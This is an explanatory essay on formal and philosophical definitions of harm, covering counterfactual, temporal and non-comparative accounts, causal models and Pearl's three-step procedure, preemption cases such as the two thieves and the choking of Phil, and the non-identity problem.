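# Formal definitions of harm and the problem of choosing a baseline

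## What a definition of harm must specify

Harm is a basic concept in ethics, medicine and law. The Hippocratic oath binds doctors to avoid it, John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to do anything that does not harm others, and legislators now write it into rules for artificial intelligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act. Yet people who rely on the word seldom define it. The philosopher Ben Bradley reviewed the existing definitions in 2012, called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with a more coherent one. Other philosophers have kept trying to define harm, and since 2022 machine-learning researchers and statisticians have proposed mathematical definitions, partly because machines have no informal sense of harm to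 rely on. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the victim's situation with.

### Five inputs

Suppose Leila has a sore knee. In the morning her pain is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her brother talks her into an hour's walk, and by evening the pain is 6. Did the walk harm her?

Answering the question requires settling five things, the first of which is the event. The walk and the brother's persuasion are different events and may need different answers, because the persuasion changed nothing if Leila would have gone out anyway. The event need not be anyone's act. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman uses the example of a branch that falls on his shoulder. He also points out that harm is relative to a person, so the question must name one. A devastating remark in a political debate harms one candidate and helps the other.

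A definition of harm must also specify a measure of well-being. A pain score is one such measure, but Leila may have enjoyed the walk enough to make up for the pain in her knee, so a measure that counts enjoyment could reverse the verdict. Most people who define harm deliberately leave the choice of measure open. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, wants any account to be compatible with different theories of welfare. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the leading account's neutrality between such theories is an illusion.

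The fourth input is the baseline, the situation we compare with the evening's 6. Candidates include the morning and an evening at home. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, reports Alastair Norcross's proposal that the conversation sets the baseline by making one alternative more salient than the rest. Norcross concluded that harm, understood this way, varies too much between conversations to play a fundamental role in ethics.

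Finally, a definition must specify how to work out what the event changed. Nobody observed the evening Leila would have spent at home, so a theory or a model must supply it. The formula in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) explicitly includes all five inputs: an action, a person (called the user), the user's utility (a number for how well things go for her), a default action for comparison, and a causal model.

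### Three accounts and three distinctions

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. On the *temporal account*, an event harms her if and only if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On a *non-comparative account*, an event harms her if and only if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disability, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

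In Leila's case, a defender of the temporal account compares her pain of 6 after the walk with the morning's 3. A defender of the counterfactual account compares it with the pain she would have had after an evening at home, which nobody measured. A non-comparativist needs no second number, but has to judge that pain at 6 is bad and that the walk caused it.

The temporal account is attractive because it uses only facts about the actual world. Immerman rejects it because of cases of slow decline, such as a patient whose disease keeps getting worse after treatment, but more slowly. She is worse off than before the treatment, even though it helped her. The before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with that of the disease, which is why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones.

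Unruh replies with a distinction that many writers blur. When Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, we can ask whether Bob is in a harmed state and, separately, whether Ann harmed him. Unruh offers the temporal comparison only as part of an account of harmed states. She says the declining patient does suffer harm, but that this doesn't settle whether the doctor inflicted it. Her reply defends the temporal view but leaves open when an act counts as harming, which a court or the designer of an automated system usually needs to know.

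A second distinction is between overall harm and harm in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm. In Hanna's example, invasive surgery that saves a patient's life harms her in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. An event is harmful overall when its harms in particular respects outweigh its benefits. Immerman tries to define overall harm and Unruh tries to define harm in one respect, so they could give opposite verdicts on the surgery without disagreeing.

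Harm also differs from wrongdoing. Leila's brother meant well, but his intentions do not change the state of her knee. Someone who kills an attacker in justified self-defence harms the attacker but does no wrong. A boulder that falls on a hiker harms her as much as if somebody had pushed it, but a boulder cannot do wrong. Hanna takes these last two points from Bradley and warns that people are more willing to call an act harmful when they already think it wrong, so their intuitions about cases may reflect blame rather than harm.

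### Causal models

Philosophers usually spell out "had it not occurred" with possible worlds. Hanna's formal statement compares how the person fares with how she fares in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. How close one world is to another is a matter of judgement. According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022), the computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced this approach with a causal model, in which equations determine what would have happened.

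In a causal model, factors outside the model set the values of the *background* variables, and each remaining variable has an equation that determines its value. A model for Leila needs only two variables with equations: W, the hours she walks, and P, her pain in the evening. Let the background variable u represent everything that decides how long she walks, including her brother, and let the background variable k represent everything other than walking that affects her knee that day, such as a bad night or damp weather. The equations are W := u and P := 2W + k. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. An extra hour of walking therefore adds 2 points of pain, while a painkiller that lowers P does not change the hours walked.

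An *intervention* is a change to the equations. To force W to 0, one replaces W := u with W := 0 and leaves the equation for pain unchanged.

What would Leila's pain have been had she stayed at home? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps.

1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what happened. Leila walked for 1 hour, so u = 1. Her pain was 6, so 6 = 2 × 1 + k, and k = 4.
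2. *Action*: change the act. Replace W := u with W := 0, and keep k at 4.
3. *Prediction*: recompute. P = 2 × 0 + 4 = 4.

The walk left her 2 points worse off than an evening at home would have. She has lost 3 points since the morning, but her knee would have caused 1 point of that loss even without the walk.

All of this depends on the equation. Suppose that walking loosens the joint and the true equation is P := −2W + k. Leila still walks for an hour and ends the day at 6, but now k must be 8. At home she would have reached 8, so the walk helped her. Nothing she observed that day shows which equation is true. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) cautions that the procedure's prerequisites may limit where it applies. Adam Wingårdh, in a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), goes further and argues that in most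 ordinary cases of harm there is no truth about whether the victim would have been better off. If he is right, a modeller who writes down a definite equation for such a case is stipulating an answer that no fact determines.

The action step also involves a choice. It changes the act by intervention, which keeps the background conditions as they were, but people do not always imagine alternatives this way. Leila might think, "I would only have refused if my knee had been really bad, and then I would have had a terrible evening." Philosophers call this *backtracking*. It keeps the causal laws intact and changes the earlier conditions until they produce the different act. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalize backtracking, cite psychological evidence that people switch between the two ways of thinking, and regard them as suited to different tasks. For defining harm, backtracking has the same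 fault as the before-and-after comparison, because it lets the state of the knee vary along with the walk. The definitions of harm by Richens and colleagues and by Beckers and colleagues both use interventions.

### Three levels of causal question

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means using records to find out whether people report more pain on days when they walk. Records alone can mislead. If Leila walks only when her knee feels good, her diary will show less pain on walking days even if every walk makes the knee worse.

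A researcher can answer a question about doing, such as what happens if people walk, by randomly assigning some people to walk and others to stay at home. Without an experiment, she must add assumptions about what causes what. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) make the general point in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

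Imagining means asking about one individual, for example whether a particular woman who took a walk and ended the day with a pain score of 6 would have had less pain if she had stayed at home. No trial shows this directly, because nobody can both take a walk and stay at home on the same evening.

A small model by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that the three questions can have three different answers. Its equations include X := a and Y := X + b, where a and b are independent background conditions that vary around an average of 0 with equal spread. X can be read as the inflammation in a knee and Y as the pain, both measured from the average. A doctor who *sees* a patient with pain of 3 should expect inflammation of 1.5, because on average half of any unusual pain is due to inflammation. If the doctor instead *produces* pain of 3, say by pinching, the pain is no evidence about the joint,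 and the expected inflammation is 0. If a particular patient has inflammation 1 and pain 2, and something had pushed *her* pain up to 3, her inflammation would still have been 1.

The three-step procedure contains all three levels. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that a calculation without the action step answers a question about seeing, and one with the action step but no abduction answers a question about doing. Only a question about what would have happened to this individual requires both steps. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that anyone who knew all the counterfactuals could work out the result of every experiment, and from those results what an observer would see.

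The reverse does not hold. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people with sore knees walk and 100 rest, and about 50 in each group end the day in severe pain. One model is that walking makes no difference to anybody, and half of the participants would have had severe pain either way. Another is that walking causes severe pain in half of them and prevents it in the other half. Both models predict the same result in this trial and in every repetition of it. But walking harmed nobody under the first model, while under the second it harmed all of the roughly 50 walkers who ended the day in severe pain. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states the general fact that two models can have identical graphs and behave identically under interventions, yet give different answers to counterfactual questions.

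### But-for causes and actual causes

A *but-for cause* is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. The three steps can test for one when the outcome either happens or does not. If any score above 5 counts as severe pain, then under the equation P := 2W + k the walk was a but-for cause of Leila's severe pain, because without it her score would have been only 4. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a section of an AI textbook, applies the same steps to the question of what would have happened in a self-driving car's crash if the car had turned left instead of braking.

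Courts rarely have an equation to work with, so they must rely on probabilities. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* describes a common judicial standard under which a plaintiff should win if and only if the defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the damage. One way to make this exact is the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that the damage would not have occurred without the act, given that both occurred. This probability concerns an individual, so outcome statistics do not generally determine it. In the imagined trial, for example, the probability for a walker in severe pain is 0 if walking makes no difference and 1 if it has opposite effects on different people.

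The but-for test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Unruh describes a man, Al, who breaks Tim's nose when somebody else would have broken it had Al not been there. Al's punch is not a but-for cause of the injury, since Tim's nose would have been broken either way, yet Al plainly broke it. This is a case of *preemption*, in which one event produces an outcome and prevents another event from producing it. An *actual cause* is an event that brought about the outcome in the particular case, whether or not there was a backup. Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed to define it with structural equations. The idea behind the version that Beckers and colleagues use is to hold fixed some fact about what really happened and then apply the but-for test. Here, the fact is that the other man never threw a punch. With that fact held fixed, Tim's nose would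 not have been broken if Al had done nothing, so Al's punch passes the test. The ordinary but-for test is the special case in which nothing is held fixed.

The counterfactual comparative account has the same form as the but-for test, with well-being in place of the outcome, so the example of Tim's nose is a problem for it too.

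## Harm by comparison: the two thieves and the withheld golf clubs

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off without it. The size of the harm is the difference between her actual well-being and the well-being she would have had without the event. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account. Adam Wingårdh, in the abstract of a paper that LSE published in July 2026, still describes counterfactual accounts as dominant.

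The counterfactual account is popular partly because it is simple and partly because it handles death well. When someone dies painlessly in her sleep, it is hard to name any bad state that she is in afterwards. A defender of the account can point instead to the years she would otherwise have lived. Her death harms her by depriving her of those years if they would have been happy, but not if they would have been miserable. The account also fits the ordinary thought that harming people means making things worse for them.

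### Three cases and a choking

Mara steals Bob's wallet, which holds $100. Nick is waiting at the next corner and would have stolen it a minute later, but he sees Mara run off and goes home. Bob would have lost the $100 even if Mara had not robbed him, so on the counterfactual account she did not harm him. Nick did nothing to Bob, so the account implies that nobody harmed him, even though he lost his money.

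In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Without the heart attack he would have lived only a moment longer, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm, unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. Philosophers call the difficulty in this case and the two thieves case the *preemption problem*.

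Another of Bradley's cases illustrates the *omission problem*, in which the account errs in the opposite direction. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them for himself. If Batman would otherwise have handed them over, his change of mind leaves Robin worse off than he would have been, so the account counts it as harming Robin. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him.

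In "Doing Away with Harm", quoted in Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Bradley considered both problems very serious and concluded that moral theorists should stop appealing to harm at all.

Most attempts to rescue the account focus on a fourth case, from Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight flies into a rage at a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have torn off Phil's arms. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the choking benefited Phil. Bradley objected that, on this view, a man could turn his assaults into benefits by becoming a lunatic who would otherwise do much worse.

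### A separate rule for free acts

Hanna defends the account against both problems. On omission, he first asks which event did the harm. Batman could also give Robin the Batmobile and doesn't, but it isn't obvious that a non-event can harm anyone. Even if Batman considers the gift and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where he forgets about it.

The golf clubs are different, because Batman already intended to give them. Here Hanna accepts the verdict that Robin is harmed, and argues for it. Someone who steals the medicine you are bringing to a dying patient harms the patient by preventing a benefit. The Joker also prevents a benefit, by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's persuasion harms Robin, so does Batman's change of mind, since both affect Robin in the same way. Hanna adds that the harm is slight. Anyone who thinks it too slight to count can require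 a minimum loss for harm, but the same problem then arises with more valuable gifts.

De Villiers-Botha criticises the defence that non-events cannot be harms. Suppose Batman walks past while Robin is drowning. On this defence, if Batman never thinks of helping, there is no event and so no harm, but a slightly kinder Batman who considers a rescue and decides against it may well harm Robin. She argues that the defence excuses exactly those people who have no regard for others.

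On preemption, Hanna again accepts part of what the account implies. He says the heart attack harms Batman in one respect, because it hurts and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future, but does not harm him overall. He takes the same view of cases in which one person forestalls another, and Mara's theft is such a case.

He does not accept the verdict on Knight, provided that Knight acted freely. For free acts, he says we should ask how Phil would have fared if Knight had not freely performed an act *of that type*. The agent's *fundamental intention* determines the type, and it is the intention we must cite to explain both what Knight did and what he would have done instead. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil. Without it he would have left Phil alone, so the choking harmed Phil.

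Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg answered with a version of the case in which Knight has other motives. He chokes Phil so that nobody will ever again speak in such an annoying voice. Had he not acted on that intention, he would have acted on a different one and torn off Phil's arms to stop him writing any more boring papers. Without the intention Knight acted on, Phil would have lost his arms, so on Hanna's rule the choking benefits him. Immerman has a similar example with a baseball bat. It is hard to believe that whether a choking harms someone depends on the motive for a different attack that never took place.

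Hanna anticipated such cases. He replies that either the agent lacks control over what he would do next, in which case the milder act really is beneficial, or the agent has a single fundamental intention that is more complex than it looked, such as "to steal from Phil or kick him". But if, on the second option, a theorist may widen the intention until it covers both acts, the intention can no longer serve as independent evidence about which comparison is right.

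### Several events at once

Neil Feit kept the original comparison and applied it to groups of events. On his principle, events together harm a person if and only if they are the smallest group such that she would have been better off had none of them occurred. Without the word "smallest", any harmful group could include irrelevant events, such as Fred Astaire's dancing in the distance.

The principle works for the heart attack. Batman would still have died without the heart attack, because the cannonball would have killed him, and removing only the cannonball makes no difference because he is already dead. He would have lived if neither had happened, so together they harm him. The principle can also handle Bob's wallet, as long as Nick's decision to rob him counts as an event. Bob would have kept his money only if Mara had not robbed him and Nick had not decided to.

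Knight is harder for Feit because the dismemberment never happens, and an event that never happens cannot belong to the group. Feit instead pairs the choking with Knight's feelings of rage. But without the rage Knight would not have touched Phil, so the rage alone is the smallest group, and the choking is excluded just as Fred Astaire is. If some other anger caused the choking, then without the choking and the murderous rage Knight would still have been furious and would probably have hurt Phil some other way. Johansson and Risberg raise both objections, and they add that Feit must still call the choking, taken alone, a benefit.

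Magnus Jedenheim-Edling is more sympathetic to accounts like Feit's. He argued in 2021 that they fare better than they first appear to but cannot deal adequately with Norcross's cases, and he proposed a new principle of plural harm that he says handles them. The paper *Plural harm* gives general reasons to doubt that any appeal to groups of events will solve the problem.

### What Knight would have done and what he could have done

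In the paper where they criticised Hanna and Feit, Johansson and Risberg also examined two defences that leave the account unchanged. One is David Boonin's analogy with a police officer who is about to write you a $25 parking ticket, but takes pity on you and instead feeds the meter with four quarters from your unlocked car. Boonin says that the officer has not harmed you, and that by the same reasoning Knight has not harmed Phil.

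Klocksiem argues in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* that the right comparison depends on context. Suppose one man breaks a victim's legs shortly before another arrives to kill the victim, sees the injuries and leaves. If the leg-breaker knew nothing of the murder plan, the natural comparison may be with a situation in which everyone leaves the victim alone, so he did harm. If he broke the legs to save the victim's life, the comparison is with the murder, so he did good.

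Johansson and Risberg give much the same answer to both. Knight *would* have dismembered Phil, but Knight *could* have left him alone, perhaps with a little more effort. With this added to the story, it is very hard to deny that the choking harmed Phil. The same is true of the parking officer if he could have walked on. Appealing to context does not help either, because the choking still seems harmful even though Norcross states what Knight would have done.

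The "would have" comparison implies that Knight does no harm. Comparing the act instead with the best thing the agent could have done for the victim avoids this result, but it implies that nearly everyone harms others. You could give a stranger everything you own, so by this standard anything else you do today harms her. Carlson discusses a version on which a person who gives a stranger $1,000 harms her if he could have given $2,000.

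From this record Johansson and Risberg concluded, in a passage that Immerman quotes, that preemption recurs systematically however theorists modify the account. They said only that this suggests giving the account up. Their argument relied on repeated failure, so it could not cover repairs that nobody had yet proposed. Jedenheim-Edling's principle came later, as did the proposals of Immerman and Thieme. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg also propose a rival account, which they claim has significant advantages over both counterfactual and causal accounts. The debate continues, and *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) maintains that the true significance of these cases has so far gone unnoticed.

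### Worse than nothing

Under Immerman's rule, an agent harms a person if and only if he leaves her worse off than if he had done nothing to her at all. The rule draws on what Phil would probably tell Knight, that he would have been much better off if Knight had just left him in peace. Knight therefore harms Phil, but Batman does not harm Robin, who is exactly as well off as if Batman had done nothing to him. This holds even if Batman gives the clubs to the Joker, which is plainly an event, so the point about non-events cannot explain that case. The rule also avoids a small absurdity in the standard account, which implies that you harm a sad friend by cheering her up with kind words if you would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that she would have enjoyed even more.

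It does not help Bob, because Nick would have taken the wallet if Mara had done nothing. Immerman discusses a lethal version, in which two rival gangsters have orders to kill the same politician, and the one who shoots him knows that the other would have done it otherwise. Under Immerman's rule, the killer does no harm. Immerman admits that this may look wrong, but argues that it is hard to avoid. If you push a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and a car coming the other way kills her, you do not seem to have harmed her, since she would have died anyway. It would also be odd to say that killing a doomed man slightly less painfully does him no harm, while killing him in exactly the way he was about to die harms him greatly.

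He also suggests judging several people's actions as a set, by asking what would have happened if none of them had done anything to the victim. This gives a sensible answer when one murderer drugs a witness and another stabs him. It doesn't help with the wallet, because Nick never did anything to Bob, so there is no second action to include in the set.

The most damaging objection to Immerman's rule is that it misjudges actions performed together, a problem that has nothing to do with preemption. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) describes Alexander, who kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Without the song, he would still have kicked him. If the kick lowers Brian's well-being by 8 points and the song raises it by 5, Brian ends up at −3, whereas he would be at 0 if Alexander had done nothing to him. Immerman's rule therefore implies that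 the singing harmed Brian. If the kick instead lowers his well-being by 3 and the song raises it by 6, Brian ends up at +3, and the rule implies that the kick did not harm him. The standard account gives the right verdict on both the song and the kick because it removes one action at a time.

One could amend the rule and ask whether Brian would have been worse off if Alexander had *only* sung than if Alexander had done nothing. This fails when actions interact. In another of their examples, a woman injects someone with two chemicals at once. Either alone would cause enormous pain, but together they cause enormous pleasure. The amended rule counts each injection as a harm, even though the person injected feels only pleasure.

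Johansson and Risberg now consider their own 2023 counterexamples less decisive. In one, Phil asks Knight the way to the library and Knight chokes him. If Knight had ignored him, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally violent brother would have choked him instead. Johansson and Risberg still lean towards saying that Knight harms Phil, but they concede that denying it is not indefensible, because Phil was already on his way to the other attack. Bob was also already on his way to Nick, so the intuition that Mara harmed him may be less secure than it first seems.

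In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme (2024) attributes the problem to the standard account's use of a single criterion for every act. Thieme argues that a situation raises prudential questions, which concern what is good or bad for a person, and that judgements of harm should focus on the acts that bear directly on those questions, the *relevant alternatives*. For Phil, the question might be whether Knight will hurt him, and then leaving him alone is a relevant alternative even though Knight would not have chosen it. But the question might equally be how badly Knight will hurt him, which makes the dismemberment relevant again. The proposal therefore needs a way to identify a situation's question without relying on our sense of who harmed whom, since that would assume the answer.

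### The wrong dartboard

The objections so far are that the account misclassifies particular events. Carlson's main argument in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* is that, even apart from such mistakes, the account breaks the link between harm and reasons. If only one of two available acts would benefit you, you surely have some reason of self-interest to choose it.

Suppose you may throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and a thin ring around it pays $1,200. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and a miss pays nothing. You can hit either board at will, but not the ring. If you hit board 1, then in the closest world where you don't, the dart lands slightly to the side, in the ring. If you hit board 2, then in the closest world where you don't, you miss and win nothing. Hitting board 1 would therefore harm you by $200 and hitting board 2 would benefit you by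 $100, yet you have no reason to aim at board 2.

Carlson argues that the problem survives even if, as a defender might object, a dart that missed board 1 could have gone anywhere. If the dart *might* have hit the ring and might have missed everything, hitting board 1 neither harms nor benefits you, while hitting board 2 still benefits you.

The same thing happens with events that nobody chooses. Suppose a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. Coin 1 wins you $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, and coin 2 loses you $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If coin 1 lands tails, the result harms you, because heads would have won you $1,000 more. If coin 2 lands tails, the result benefits you, because heads would have lost you $1,000 more. Yet the "harmful" result leaves you $2,000 richer than the "beneficial" one, since you gain $1,000 in the first case and lose $1,000 in the second.

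The problem arises because each option has its own baseline. Comparing every option with the best one available solves it, but implies that a gift of $1,000 harms the stranger who receives it. Another solution is to say that an act harms only *relative to* a stated alternative. Hitting board 1 then correctly counts as a benefit relative to hitting board 2. Bradley objects that almost every act harms somebody relative to one alternative and benefits her relative to another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming. Immerman's rule, which Carlson does not consider, avoids the problem in the dartboard example. Throwing no dart pays nothing whichever board you had in mind, so both hits are benefits compared with not throwing. Any baseline that is the same for all the options has this advantage.

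Feit replies that harm should have a more limited role in moral theory than philosophers usually give it. His 2022 answer to Carlson, Johansson and Risberg is titled "How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits". *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence is unsuccessful. Hanna had made the related point that an account of harm need only identify harms and can leave it to other theories to say how much each one matters. The dart thrower can manage without the concept of harm, since she can compare $1,000 with $100 directly. But the problem in Carlson's example is that the words "harm" and "benefit" point her towards the wrong board, not that the harm matters too little. Anyone who follows a rule such as "do no harm" relies on those words.

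### Picking the comparison without knowing the answer

Each repair still defines harm by comparison but compares the outcome with something different. The table applies the standard rule, then Hanna's, Immerman's and Feit's, to the four cases. "Harm" in the table means overall harm.

| Comparison situation | Mara takes the wallet | The heart attack | Knight chokes Phil | Batman keeps the clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
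| The event does not occur | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| The agent does not act on that fundamental intention (free acts only) | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The agent, or the event, does nothing to the person | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| None of the smallest group of events occurs | Harm, jointly with Nick's decision | Harm, jointly with the cannonball | Disputed | Harm |

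Mara's theft, taken by itself, does not harm Bob under any of these rules. Some authors who work with causal models conclude that it does harm him, because they hold fixed the fact that Nick never robbed him.

A rule for choosing the comparison is useful only if someone with no opinion about the verdict could apply it. The standard rule passes this test, and so does Feit's, once we know which events there are. Both can give unwelcome answers because nobody can adjust them case by case. Hanna's rule passes if fundamental intentions are psychological facts that we can discover independently, but it fails when he redescribes them to deal with a difficult example. Klocksiem makes the comparison depend on context, but people who disagree about who harmed whom are likely to disagree about the context too.

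Immerman comes closest to a simple rule that also gives attractive verdicts, but anyone applying it must first decide where the action begins. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. If we treat this as one course of action, Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. If we look only at the taking back, Batman harmed him. Immerman welcomes this flexibility because people's intuitions conflict here. De Villiers-Botha thinks the omission and preemption problems both arise because we judge harm using assumptions about well-being that a purely formal comparison leaves out. If she is right, better rules for choosing the comparison situation will not be enough, because those assumptions already guide the choice.

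## Harm without comparison: the child who could not have been better off

Bob, Phil and Robin would all have existed whatever anyone did to them, so there is always another situation to compare with theirs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that allows no such comparison. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life, with lasting effects, although his life is worth living. Had she waited, she would have had a different child and given that child a good start. Many people think she should have waited, and that the reason has to do with what the boy suffers. The *non-identity problem* is to explain how that can be so when her decision left him no worse off.

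Call the boy Owen, and the child she would have had later Ruth. Suppose Owen's life contains 40 units of well-being, Ruth's would have contained 70, and a life with 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The counterfactual account compares how Owen fares with how he would have fared without the girl's decision. But Owen grew from a particular egg and sperm. As McMahan points out in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, a child conceived at another time would develop from different ones, and so would be a different child. If the girl waits, Ruth is born and Owen never exists.

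*Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) considers two ways to compare Owen's life with never existing. If someone who never exists has no level of well-being, there is nothing to compare with Owen's 40, so he is not worse off. If never existing counts as 0, he is 40 units better off, and his mother benefited him. Ruth's 70 cannot be his baseline, because harm is relative to a person and the 70 would have been hers. His own past cannot be the baseline either, because he had none. The formula of Richens and colleagues has the same problem, because it requires the utility that the same user would have had under the default action.

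The problem also arises in public policy. In an example from *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (Harman 2004), a government considers relaxing its rules on radioactive waste. The new rules would change which plants firms build, who gets which job and which trucks are on the road, and so who meets whom and when they conceive. Generations later the waste leaks, and people die young of cancer. None of them would have existed under the old rules, so on the counterfactual account the policy harmed none of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, this reasoning excuses a "disturbingly large" share of future-directed choices.

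One response is to accept that nobody is harmed but say that the girl should have waited because a world with Ruth in it is better, though not better for anyone in particular. On that view Owen has no complaint of his own, but non-comparativists think he does.

### What takes the place of the baseline

Harman drops the baseline and says that you harm someone if you cause him pain, physical or mental discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Owen's emotional problems count, and his mother caused them by conceiving him, so on this account she harmed him. The account also gives attractive results in two of the earlier cases, since Knight causes Phil pain and Robin is not in a bad state without his golf clubs.

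Harman still has to explain why the good things in Owen's life don't excuse his mother. She answers that Ruth would have enjoyed good things too, so they give no reason to conceive now rather than later, while the harm does give a reason to wait. This argument applies only if waiting would allow the mother to have a child without the harm. If a woman has a permanent condition that would make any child of hers deaf, waiting would not avoid the harm, and the benefits of the child's life do count in favour of having it. Harman thinks such benefits can justify a harm if they are large enough relative to its severity, but that some harms are too bad to justify at all. She regards these as the hard cases, and people do disagree about them.

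Seana Shiffrin replaces the baseline with the person's own will. For her, harm is a condition so alien to a person that it conflicts substantially with his will or creates a severe gap between the condition and his will. In her best-known example, from a 1999 paper on procreation, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. He cannot reach them to ask, so he drops gold bars from a plane, and one of them breaks an islander's arm. The islander is now far richer and may be better off overall. Shiffrin argues that the donor has still harmed him and owes him something for it, because nobody may impose an injury on a person without his consent merely to make him better off. Parents also impose a life, with its injuries, on someone who could not be asked. A course handout on the paper, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility,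 and the Significance of Harm’*, connects this with the law. We tend to think that people are entitled to damages if and only if they have suffered harm, which raises the question of what to say about Jimmy, who has a painful condition that he could not have been born without.

Michael Rabenberg, in *Harm* (2015), objects that Shiffrin's test misclassifies some cases. Mice probably have no wills, but we can certainly harm them. A man so depressed that he wants nothing suffers harm if someone breaks his arm. A child whose parent orders her out of the mud is in a condition that conflicts fiercely with her will, but she suffers no harm. Shiffrin says she is seeking a core notion of harm that matters in moral theory, and that damage to plants and insects is harm in an extended sense. Rabenberg replies that killing and maiming are about as central to moral theory as anything could be, and that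 animals can suffer both.

Matthew Hanser defines harm in terms of loss rather than a baseline. On his *event-based account*, harm is something that happens to a person rather than a state she is in, and the simplest case is the loss of a basic good such as sight or intelligence. He adds *derivative* harms, which are preventions. Stopping someone from gaining a basic good is a second-level harm, stopping someone else from preventing a loss is a third-level harm, and so on without limit. Rabenberg objects that on this view a person who suffers a level-100 harm suffers 50 harms, one on top of another.

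Hanser's account fits the victims of the radioactive waste, who lose their health because of the leak. It is harder to apply to a child with a condition from birth, because he never had the good in question. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser treats the two cases separately and asks whether an account like his can extend to parents who conceive a disabled child.

### A rescue, a lottery win and a death

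Suppose a rescuer can pull an unconscious woman from a burning car only by breaking her arm. She would have died otherwise, so on the counterfactual account the rescue benefits her overall. On Harman's account, the rescuer harms her. Harman says the same of surgeons. In Harman's view, a life-saving operation is obviously permissible, and it is permissible because it prevents a greater harm than it causes. Counting the cut as a harm explains why surgery is a last resort.

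A comparativist can also say that the broken arm is a harm in one respect. But the rescue and the gold bars both leave someone with a broken arm and better off overall, and Shiffrin thinks only the rescue is justified, because the rescuer prevents a greater harm while the donor only confers a benefit. To draw that line, we need to know whether a person was heading for something bad, not just whether she ended up better off than she would have been. This seems to me the strongest case for a non-comparative notion of harm, and it doesn't depend on any puzzle about who exists.

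The non-comparative account does worse on the second test. Dina wins $1 million in a lottery, and the next morning a thief takes half of it. She is still $500,000 richer than she was last week. She is not in pain, ill or disabled, so nothing on Harman's list applies to her, yet the thief seems to have harmed her. In Hanser's version, which doesn't involve money, a genius suffers a brain injury that leaves her with average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state, but she seems to have suffered a serious harm.

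In a milder case, Shiffrin accepts the unwelcome verdict that a billionaire who accidentally loses $1,000 is not harmed. She finds it troubling that a theory of harm should make every redistribution of undeserved wealth harmful by definition. Rabenberg answers that redistribution does harm people, perhaps justifiably, and that stealing the money would have wronged the billionaire but caused no more harm than the accidental loss. Unruh points out that losses generally give people a claim to compensation, while failures to gain do not. A non-comparativist can base Dina's claim on her property rights, but that reply is less helpful for the genius, whose injury may have been nobody's fault.

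Harman has a better reply. She says that causing one of the states on her list is a sufficient condition for harming someone, not a necessary one. Dina's loss is therefore not a counterexample, because there may be other ways of being harmed. But the list then no longer explains what all harms have in common.

Death raises a different problem because, if it is just ceasing to exist, it leaves the victim in no state, bad or otherwise, as Pitcovski (2022) notes in *Explaining Harm*. Harman explicitly includes death on her list. Hanser describes it as the loss of one's vital powers. Rabenberg objects that you can lose a bicycle because you can exist without it, but you cannot exist without your vital powers. Hanser has since granted that death is a special case, and Shiffrin has suggested the same.

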